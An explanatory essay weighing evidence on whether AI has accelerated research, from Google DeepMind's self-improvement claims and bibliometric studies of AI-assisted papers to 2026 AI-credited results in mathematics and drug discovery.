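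In an interview published on 29 November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International uses the term here for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, although it often means AI that designs them without help. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models.

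### Can both statements be true?

Both statements can be true, because AI can be a major cause of progress without making progress faster than before. AI research may get harder as the easy improvements run out, and a laboratory would then need more researchers, more chips or better tools each year just to keep the same pace. If AI supplied part of that extra effort, it would be an important reason for the laboratory's progress even though the pace hadn't changed. AI's effect is the difference between the laboratory's current pace and the pace it would have had without AI, which can't be inferred from its past pace.

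A moderate acceleration would also be hard to see. Suppose AI made Google DeepMind's researchers 1.3 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule, progress would be about 1.16 times as fast. If the company's models had been gaining ten points a year on a hypothetical capability index, they would now gain 5.8 points in six months instead of five. The timing of one release could hide that difference. A company could honestly call such a speedup insignificant, although "major factor" would then be a generous description.

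Timing may also explain some of the contrast. The safety report uses data up to September, and Kavukcuoglu spoke two months and several releases later. AI's share of code changes rose quickly over the summer, so the effect could have grown by late November.

But the October finding is stronger evidence about pace. Google DeepMind reached it in a formal risk assessment, while Kavukcuoglu's reported remark came with no estimate of how much faster the work was going. The finding also fits what Anthropic said in April, when it saw a real acceleration that was well short of a doubling. Another company could easily judge such an effect too small to be significant. Both companies had models far stronger than GPT-4, and their research suits AI better than most laboratory science does.

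## Looking for a change of pace across the sciences

An AI company can track how much code it writes and how long its projects take, but nobody keeps such records for biology or physics. Researchers who want to know whether AI has sped up a whole field therefore have to rely on published papers. Several teams have analyzed hundreds of thousands or millions of them. Scientists who use AI seem to publish more, but the teams disagree about whether science as a whole has changed.

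### Five ways to measure a field's pace

There is no agreed measure of the pace of discovery. Each of the usual substitutes can rise while discovery stays flat.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can rise without faster discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | New publications | Writing gets cheaper, or authors split one study into several papers |
| Citations | References from later papers | Reference lists get longer |
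| Disruption index | Later papers that cite a work but not its sources | Citing habits change |
| Patents | Inventions that someone claims to own | Firms file more claims on the same inventions |
| Expert rankings | Specialists' opinions of past discoveries | Experts favour work that is recent or in fashion |

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reference lists in computer science papers on arXiv grew from an average of 682 words in 2015 to 1,261 in 2025. ArXiv is a website where researchers post preprints, which are papers that no journal has reviewed yet. When every paper cites more, the average paper also collects more citations, whether or not it is more useful.

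The disruption index is meant to separate work that opens a new direction from work that extends an old one. If a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite the discovery alone. If it builds on earlier work, they should cite both. Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, use a simple version:

CD = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, and Nⱼ is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references. A paper with seven citations of the first kind and three of the second scores 0.4.

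Yan and Ni followed authors across about two million papers from 2021 to 2024. In 2021, an author's papers tended to score lower on disruption when more of the text looked AI-written, but from 2023 such papers tended to score higher. Yan and Ni warn that the disruption index doesn't measure scientific value. Scores could rise without research becoming more original if language models suggest unusual references, because later authors are less likely to cite the same ones.

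Patents don't cover most of mathematics and basic science. Expert rankings come closest to measuring discovery, but they are slow, because a specialist asked in 2026 can't yet know which results from 2025 will last.

### Faster than what?

Even a perfect measure would need a baseline and, as at Google DeepMind, the past pace may be a poor one. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation that many economic models share:

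growth = number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that the number of researchers has risen substantially across many industries, products and firms, while research productivity has fallen sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Maintaining it takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

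An 18-fold fall in productivity over about 45 years is roughly 6 per cent a year. Suppose a field declining at that rate stops hiring and gives everyone an AI tool that makes them 1.3 times as productive. Its pace rises by 30 per cent at first, but falls back to where it started in about four years. Someone who compared only the first and last years would conclude that the tool did nothing, even though the pace would have dropped by more than a fifth without it.

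The size of the fall depends on counting every doubling as equal progress, although each one adds far more components than the last. The fall may also be slower in other fields than in chip-making.

The number of papers was already climbing before ChatGPT. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, cite an estimate that the world's scientists published 1.92 million articles in 2016 and 2.82 million in 2022, a rise of almost 7 per cent a year. They then looked at mathematics on arXiv, which listed 47,127 papers between January and August 2026. How unusual that number is depends heavily on the comparison:

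| Compared with | Excess in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The same months of 2025 | 33.5% |
| The trend from 2018 to November 2022, continued | 36.8% |
| The trend from 2020 to November 2022, continued | 62.1% |
| A weighted mix of other fields on arXiv | 11.9% |

Nee and colleagues prefer the last comparison. They weighted the other fields so that the mix followed mathematics closely through 2025, then checked whether the two separated in 2026. The method's main strength is that it removes growth shared by all the fields. But if AI also raised output in the other fields, the method removes that effect too, so 11.9 per cent may underestimate AI's total effect.

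The timing is more informative for our question. Mathematics stayed within 2 per cent of the mix from 2023 to 2025 and diverged from it only in 2026, three years after GPT-4's release. Even then, a count of papers can't show how much mathematics advanced, because it gives a routine exercise the same weight as the proof of a famous conjecture.

### More preprints after scientists start using AI

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at individual scientists instead of whole fields. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for social science and law).

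Most authors don't say whether they used a language model, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred it from the wording of abstracts. They took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. If the wording of a later abstract was close enough to the rewritten versions, they counted it as AI-assisted. They called an author an "adopter" from the first such abstract onward. They compared adopters' monthly preprint counts before and after that point with those of similar authors who had not adopted. They left out the core areas of AI research, which were growing quickly anyway.

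After adoption, output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN. The gains were largest for authors who probably had the most trouble writing in English. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3 per cent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 40.0 per cent for authors with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries.

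That difference suggests that much of the gain came from help with writing. If so, the bioRxiv figure probably doesn't represent 53 per cent more biological research. Writing takes only two of the 42 months in the liver example, and help with it doesn't shorten the time mice need to age. The extra preprints may report results that would otherwise have gone unpublished, or split the same studies into smaller papers. Publishing old results can be useful, but it is a one-off gain.

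Kusumegi and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused the increase. Scientists chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been about to publish more anyway. The method of dating adoption may also make a busy year look like a result of adoption, because an author who posts more abstracts has more chances for one of them to look AI-written. The detector misses people who heavily rewrite the model's text, and it can't tell which co-author used the model.

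### When polished prose stopped being a good sign

The same team asked whether the extra papers were good. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether a journal or conference had published each preprint by June 2024.

Complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, so it doesn't depend only on which preprints had been published in a journal in time to be counted.

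This shows that elaborate prose used to be weak evidence of careful work but has become weak evidence of careless work in AI-assisted papers. It doesn't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average, but it does make it risky to treat the extra preprints as equal to the old ones. If 50 of 100 preprints used to hold up and 50 of 136 do now, output would have risen by 36 per cent without any increase in discovery.

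### What Bing Chat changed about reading

One part of the study comes close to testing GPT-4 itself. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Google had no equivalent in wide use, so the launch created a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes conditions for one group but not another. Kusumegi and colleagues had records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, including whether the reader had come from Bing or Google. They measured how Bing users' reading changed after the launch and subtracted the change among Google users.

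Bing users opened books 26.3 per cent more often than expected from the comparison. The papers they opened were also slightly newer, by 0.18 years at the median, and had fewer citations. Authors who adopted language models also began citing more books and newer work.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 in a search engine did not send everyone to the same famous papers, which some researchers had feared chatbots would do. It is better evidence than the output figures because the launch date had nothing to do with how busy any scientist was. However, people chose their search engine, and some may have moved to Bing for the chatbot. Reading more widely may help a scientist find a neglected result, but nobody tracked whether these readers discovered anything.

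### Has AI narrowed science?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to classify each paper as using AI or not, based on its title and abstract. On a sample, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts.

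"AI" here means any machine-learning method used in the research, and most of the AI papers don't involve chatbots. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into groups and are decades older than GPT-4. Only 0.75 per cent of the papers used AI.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. These figures don't measure how much AI sped up their work. When tracking careers, Hao and colleagues counted scientists as AI users if they had published at least one paper that used AI, and scientists who publish more have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 1 per cent chance of using AI, a scientist with ten papers would have about a 10 per cent chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 100 papers would have a 63 per cent chance.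 Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which removes some of this bias, but they accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Hao and colleagues measured how much ground the research covers with a program that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of 1,000 papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its furthest paper. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less ground than batches of other papers, and the gap appeared in more than 70 per cent of some 200 subfields. They think the main reason is that AI needs a lot of data, so scientists who use it move towards questions where data are plentiful.

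They also measured how often papers that cite the same work cite one another:

EG = 2k / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of papers that cite the original and k is the number of citations among them. If ten papers cite an original, there are 45 possible links, and nine actual ones give a score of 20 per cent. The score was 22 per cent lower for AI papers. Hao and colleagues see this as a sign that people crowd around popular results without building on each other's work.

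A more optimistic interpretation is that a useful method attracts users from distant specialities who have no reason to cite each other. Consistent with this, papers that cite an AI paper cover a 3.46 per cent wider range of topics than papers that cite other papers.

The claim that AI narrows science has a bigger gap. Papers that share a tool, perhaps even electron microscopes, will often resemble each other more than papers that don't. To show that science as a whole had narrowed, Hao and colleagues would need evidence that the AI papers replaced work that would have been more varied.

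AlphaFold, the best-known AI tool in biology, may even have broadened research. The Google DeepMind program predicts the shapes of proteins. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold with proteins whose structure was already known. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the second, but they had not yet found an increase in early drug development aimed at the first group.

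### Few breaks in the trend

Bekkerman and colleagues looked for the narrowing directly, in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers came from computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences. For each field and each measure, they fitted a line that could bend in 2022:

y = β₀ + β₁ × (year − 2015) + β₂ × max(0, year − 2022)

β₁ is the yearly change before the bend and β₂ is the difference afterwards. If β₂ is close to zero, the old trend simply continued.

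The study measured topic diversity by comparing how often random pairs of papers used various scientific terms. The distance between two papers is 0 if their use of terms is identical and 1 if they share none. The average distance barely changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science, it had been falling since at least 2015, long before ChatGPT, and fell slightly more slowly after 2022.

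Diversity in the health and life sciences seemed to drop sharply after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases on topics such as licences, ethics approval and data sharing. Journals had been standardising these statements, which made papers look more alike without changing their subjects. The decline may still have sped up in the health sciences, where one test favoured a faster decline by about seven to one, but that evidence disappeared when the researchers left out 2025.

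Computer science did depart from its earlier trend. Annual output from Asia was growing by about 1,000 papers a year before 2022 and by about 4,500 a year afterwards. Output also accelerated in North America and Europe. Language models probably helped, but so did the boom in research about AI, and these counts can't separate the two effects.

The finding of few breaks is also tentative. Each line is based on 11 yearly figures, only three of them from after 2022, so a moderate change could easily go undetected.

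### How both studies can be right

The disagreement comes mostly from the definition of AI and the choice of comparison.

| Study | What counts as AI | What is compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Abstracts worded like GPT-3.5's | Authors before and after adoption, against non-adopters | 36 to 60% more preprints |
| Hao and colleagues | Machine-learning methods in the research | Papers with AI and papers without | AI papers cover 4.63% less ground |
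| Bekkerman and colleagues | No measure of AI use, only the date | Whole fields before and after 2022 | Few breaks in trend |

Hao and colleagues compare a small set of papers with the rest, while Bekkerman and colleagues average over all papers. If AI papers made up 0.75 per cent of a field, only about one random pair in 18,000 would consist of two AI papers. Bekkerman and colleagues drew 100,000 pairs per field and year when comparing scientific terms, so about six pairs in each sample would be of that kind. Even if AI papers were much more alike than other papers, the average would hardly change.

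So AI-based research could be narrower than other research while science as a whole stays as varied as before. If AI methods spread to a large share of papers, the two measures should begin to agree, unless the AI papers themselves become more varied.

Studying the text of papers can also miss changes in how people work. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) used authors' statements of who did what in 117,211 papers from the journal PLOS ONE. After ChatGPT's release, the number of people working on each task fell below its earlier trend, particularly for conceiving, carrying out and writing up the study. Authors also did a narrower range of tasks. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together before.

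A laboratory that needs fewer people for each task may be able to run more projects, so this could be an early sign of a research speed-up. But Bianchini and Coroama relied on ChatGPT's release date rather than records of who used the tool, and the pandemic was ending at about the same time. All the papers come from one journal.

### More papers and the same number of reviewers

A rise in papers could even delay discoveries if the people who check them can't keep up. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth repeats a comparison of this problem to widening a road when the traffic is waiting at a tollbooth.

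Suppose the reviewers in a field can handle 1,000 papers a month and receive exactly that many. Submissions then rise by 36 per cent and reviewing gets no faster. After a year, 4,320 papers are waiting, and a new one must wait more than four months. After two years the wait is nearly nine months. In the liver example, tripling the speed of all the reading, choosing, coding and writing saved only six months. The queue would by then cancel that gain, and it would also delay good papers from laboratories that never used AI.

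Real journals would not let the queue grow like this. Editors would reject more papers unread or accept less careful reviews. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, point out that journals traditionally don't pay reviewers, so they can't raise wages when reviewers are scarce. They describe a feedback loop that threatens to overload the system. For example, tired reviewers could make more mistakes, which would give weak papers a better chance at good journals and encourage their authors to submit more of them. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes an earlier model by Tan and colleagues with a similar turning point. More submissions improve a journal at first, because it has more to choose from, but beyond a saturation level they make it worse.

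Complex prose used to help editors sort papers quickly. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that as it becomes less useful for this, editors will rely more on the reputation of authors and universities, which would hurt the same newcomers who got help with their writing from language models.

The delay may be smaller than in the example, because preprints let specialists read a result before any journal accepts it and AI can do some of the checking. Researchers have already run a randomised trial of AI feedback on preprints. But a reader with 136 preprints instead of 100 still has to decide which to trust.

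The model by Duede and colleagues also gives a reason to expect more papers, and thinner ones. When AI speeds up the work that every publication requires, such as formatting and figures, it becomes worthwhile to publish projects that researchers would once have dropped. Researchers also stop improving each paper sooner, as they do when reading gets faster.

A small example shows how much the number of papers and their value can diverge. The figures are invented, but the calculation follows the model. A researcher needs a month to find out a project's value, and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Publishing takes another month of required work. Each further month of optional work adds 63 per cent of the value still missing. AI then halves the required work.

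| | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of projects published | 58% | 65% | +7 points |
| Papers per year | 2.8 | 3.4 | +24% |
| Scientific value per year | 1.58 | 1.80 | +14% |
| Value per paper | 0.58 | 0.53 | −8% |

The researcher produces more science, but the paper count overstates the gain by more than half. The example also leaves out the time others spend reading and reviewing the extra papers.

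### What this can reveal about GPT-4

GPT-4 was among the best models available for about 18 months, from March 2023 until OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The liver project takes 42 months, including the time for a second laboratory to repeat the main result. If the project had started on the day of GPT-4's release, it would have ended in September 2026, later than the last month in any of these datasets. The team would also have switched to better models long before then, so even a complete record of the project would not isolate GPT-4's contribution.

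The study by Kusumegi and colleagues fits the period best because its data end in June 2024, before models that reason at length were released. But it can't separate the effects of GPT-4 from those of GPT-3.5, a weaker model that anyone could use for free and that supplied the examples for the detector. Only the Bing Chat result is specific to GPT-4, and it concerns reading.

These data are better at ruling out a very large effect than at detecting a small one. Projects in mathematics and computer science can take months instead of years, so a general doubling of research speed in 2023 should have had time to show up there. A gain of 10 or 20 per cent could have gone unnoticed. The increase of 36 to 60 per cent among adopters is larger, but it measures preprints rather than research speed. Even if AI caused all of it and the extra preprints were as good as the rest, it would fall short of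 a doubling.

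## Judging discoveries credited to AI

Counts of papers and citations can't show whether AI has helped anyone find something important. Individual discoveries can, and 2026 produced many of them, mostly in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Five questions help to judge how much a discovery owes to AI and how much sooner it came:

1. Is it new? A model may have found an answer that was already in print, or joined known pieces in a way nobody had tried.
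2. How did people check it? A formal proof gives much better grounds for belief than a test on cells in a dish.
3. Who chose the problem? Choosing well is a large part of research, and a company that tries a long list of problems may announce only its successes.
4. What did people contribute? They may have supplied the method, or picked the best of many outputs.
5. Would it have come soon anyway? The gain depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI.

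### How a model disproved Erdős's conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A finer grid does better. Take the points with whole-number coordinates and look for pairs that are √65 apart. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point well inside the grid has 16 such neighbours, which makes about 8n pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1. By using numbers that are sums of two squares in even more ways, Erdős reached

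n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹, but the exponent does not shrink as n grows, which Erdős had thought impossible.

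Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which works roughly like this:

1. Replace the grid with a richer number system, called a number field, in which each number has a position in f different planes at once.
2. Find the numbers that lie exactly one unit from the centre in every plane. Call this set U.
3. Take all the points within some radius of the centre in every plane. Adding a member of U to a point moves it exactly one unit in each plane, so a point away from the edge has a partner for every member of U.
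4. Keep one plane and discard the rest. The partners are still one unit apart.

If there are at most A^f points and at least ½B^f pairs, then

pairs ≥ ½ × points^(log B / log A)

The exponent is above 1 whenever B is larger than A. The hard part is keeping A and B fixed while f grows without limit. The model did this with infinite towers of number fields, which number theorists had known how to build since the 1960s.

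The result is new, but it combines existing ideas. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, acknowledged in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper, objected that the model's paper did not cite closely related earlier ideas.

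The proof was easy to check. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, says he was soon convinced that it was correct. Victor Wang thinks it helped that the simplified argument fits in a few pages, because experts might have been less willing to check a longer one.

Erdős chose the problem, and OpenAI tested the model on it as part of a collection of his problems. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of problems the model failed to solve. Wood points out that one success also doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. If AI produced 50 wrong proofs for every correct one, and an expert needed a day to reject each wrong proof, each correct proof would require ten working weeks of checking.

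The model produced the mathematics in one attempt. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation, and the nine mathematicians simplified and generalised the argument. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years* reports that OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning instead of its original output. That makes it harder for outsiders to see how the model reached its result.

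### Would people have found it?

The conjecture's 80-year survival doesn't show that people were far from disproving it. Thomas Bloom lists what a mathematician would have needed: time to spend on the problem, a serious intention to disprove something Erdős believed, faith that other number fields were worth exploring, and enough specialist algebra to finish. Few people can have met all four conditions. Sawin adds that those who tried might have given up because, with any one number field, the natural calculation gives the same bound that Erdős found, with no hint that a sequence of ever larger fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using larger fields, but such constructions are hard to control and often fail.

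Wood believes that the experts behind the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. But without the model's proof, they would have had no particular reason to look. On this account, the model's advantage was partly that it could put effort into an approach most specialists had dismissed.

Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure how far experts were from the answer. Suppose they receive hints coded as k binary digits. Without the hints, they could still try all 2^k possibilities, so the difficulty of a proof is something like

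2^k + t

where t is the time they need to finish the proof once they have the hints. Gowers thinks the hints for this problem would be short. They would include looking for a counterexample, generalising the best known construction, and trying larger and larger number fields while keeping the primes small. He suspects that an earlier human proof of a related Erdős conjecture would have needed many more. He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof, but he expected AI to solve problems soon that would be harder to explain away.

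Other mathematicians have already built on the result. Smithsonian magazine reports that Bloom, Sawin and colleagues used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom, who had already thought about that problem a good deal, said that people try harder once they know something might be possible. Part of the gain from an AI discovery may therefore come from the work it leads people to do.

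### The Unique Games Conjecture

According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October 2026. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and which concerns puzzles with many constraints, such as "these two numbers must differ by three". The conjecture states that even if some solution satisfies nearly all the constraints, finding one that satisfies more than a small fraction is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that experts believe have none. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximation is also NP-hard.

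OpenAI supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Apparently no person understood the proof when it came out. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She also said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", so the proof did more than combine familiar tools.

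People contributed little directly to most of the results in the release. According to OpenAI, most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). But people had posed the famous problems and written the literature the model was trained on.

It is harder to judge when people would have proved the conjecture without AI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of OpenAI's proof reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert, on 11 September. Three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. Researchers were clearly making progress, so AI saved less time than one might assume from the age of the problem. But a full proof can still be many years away after such a milestone.

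### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the method taught in school takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that the number of steps can approach with any method for very large matrices. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is below 3, and later work lowered the known upper limit to about 2.37.

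OpenAI's October release included a matrix multiplication method with exponent 9/4, meaning that doubling the matrix size n multiplies the work by about 4.8. On 24 November the company added a 111-page paper proving that no method can do better (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Many experts had been confident that the exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected a proof of any value above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the field's most famous open problem.

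People have checked both the faster method and the Lean proof. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, worked through the method within three weeks of its release. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed two separate checking programs.

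This is the clearest case of a discovery that people were unlikely to make soon. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the upper limit from 2.3755 to 2.3713. At that rate, reaching 2.25 would have taken about another thousand years, so the usual approach was not close to getting there. But mathematics doesn't advance steadily, and someone might have thought of OpenAI's completely different method at any time.

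The result may still have little practical effect, because ω describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become very large and does not show which method is fastest at the sizes computers handle. Aaronson also thinks it may take years for people to understand the new proofs, and until then others can't easily build on them.

### A record built on a human idea

AI has done something more modest in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are fractions. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution (3, 5). The tangent at that point meets the curve again at another solution, (1.29, 0.383), and the process can continue forever. The rank, which is 1 for this curve, is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions, apart from a finite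 number of exceptions.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (November 2026) traces the record for the highest known rank of an elliptic curve. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the record in days. Other searchers have since found three curves of rank at least 32.

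The curves are new and easy to check. The web page *Rank ≥ 32* gives the equation of one curve and 32 points on it. Anyone can check that the points satisfy the equation, and a standard calculation shows whether they are independent.

But all the new curves came from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, found several more surfaces that work, and estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. So people supplied the main idea, and AI helped them use it on a much larger scale. People could probably have raised the record without AI, though perhaps not three times in a few months.

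Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, had half expected a new record every week after August, which would have suggested a secret general method. No such method has appeared. A faster search is a real task speed-up, but the question mathematicians most want to settle, whether the rank has any upper limit, is still open.

### From cells in a dish to patients

Laboratory discoveries are harder to judge. Two of the best-known AI systems in this area, Google's AI co-scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, appeared in 2025. The AI co-scientist uses several agents, built on Gemini 2.0, to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Robin also analyses experimental results and uses them to suggest the next experiments. In both projects, people did the laboratory work.

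The table shows how far their ideas got in the first published tests. It also includes rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, because it has been tested in patients.

| Project | What people tested | Where they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist, leukaemia | Drugs it suggested, most developed for other uses | Human cancer cells | Several slowed the cells' growth |
| AI co-scientist, liver scarring | Drugs against three suggested targets | Organoids (tiny lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue) | Drugs against two targets reduced scarring |
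| AI co-scientist, bacterial DNA | How certain pieces of DNA spread between species | Bacteria, before the AI was asked | Its leading hypothesis matched an unpublished finding |
| Robin, dry macular degeneration | Existing drugs for a common cause of blindness | Human retinal cells | Ripasudil helped the cells clear debris |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | A new drug | 71 patients, for 12 weeks | Lung capacity rose on the highest dose and fell on placebo |

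The bacterial result attracted the most attention, because the AI co-scientist took two days to propose an explanation that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had reached after about ten years. But *New Scientist* later reported that the team had published an important part of the answer in 2023, and that the system had access to that paper. Penadés replied that the pieces were already in print and the system had put them together. Putting them together is still useful, but most of the ten years went into experiments, which the AI did not have to do.

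The other ideas were not entirely new either. A specialist told *New Scientist* that the liver drugs were already known to reduce scarring, and doctors in Japan already use ripasudil to treat glaucoma. Reusing a drug can save years because its safety is partly known, but someone else would also have been more likely to try an existing drug.

The liver study offers a small direct comparison between AI and a human expert. Two of the AI's three suggestions worked. Gary Peltz, the Stanford researcher who led the study, also tested drugs against two targets he had chosen himself, and neither worked. The difference is encouraging, but it could easily be luck. A drug that reduces scarring in an organoid may still fail in a person, because an organoid has no blood supply or immune system.

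Insilico used AI both to identify the target of its drug rentosertib and to design the molecule. In the trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo. The groups were small and the trial's main purpose was to test safety, so larger trials are needed to show whether the drug works. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate, then more than four years to reach these published results. The project began in 2019, before GPT-4 existed, so it can't be credited to a GPT-4-level language model.

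### Cheap checks and costly checks

A computer can check a formal proof in hours, while testing a treatment takes months or years of experiments. As with research ideas, fast checks let a model try and discard many bad attempts, which a laboratory that works with mice doesn't have time to do.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of agents' ability to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than its abilities will.

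Whether a result has a clear measure of success is separate from how long it takes to check. A clinical trial can have a clear measure of success and still take years. A paper on a new research question may take an afternoon to read, yet experts may disagree about whether it was worth writing. In mathematics in 2026, the questions were precise and the answers were quick to check, so the results there are strong evidence about mathematics but weaker evidence about medicine.

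Better models can also shorten the experimental stage by choosing experiments well. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, combine a language model that proposes designs with a statistical model that predicts how well each will work and how uncertain that prediction is. The system tests the most promising or informative designs and updates its predictions after each result. After 200 evaluations in an antibody-design task, its best designs had 18.2 per cent lower binding energy than those from a language model alone. Lower binding energy means that an antibody holds its target more tightly, but not necessarily that it helps a patient.

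The reply is convincing about the number of experiments but not about how long each one takes. If better choices halved the 14 months of experiments in the liver example, the project would take 35 months instead of 42. Better choices could matter more across many projects, because a higher success rate would yield more treatments from the same number of trials, even if the first treatment arrived no sooner.

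Kapoor and colleagues also argue that identifying a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis. In medicine, the next question is whether computer simulation or different rules could speed up drug testing. AI may help with the simulations, but regulators would still have to decide when to trust them.

### What these cases show about GPT-4

None of the 2026 proofs came from a GPT-4-level model. The unit distance disproof came more than three years after GPT-4's release. OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it began training on 28 August 2026 had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. Litt called the unit distance disproof the first result AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself, and Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close. If GPT-4 could do such work alone, mathematicians would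 probably have seen an example in the three years they could use it.

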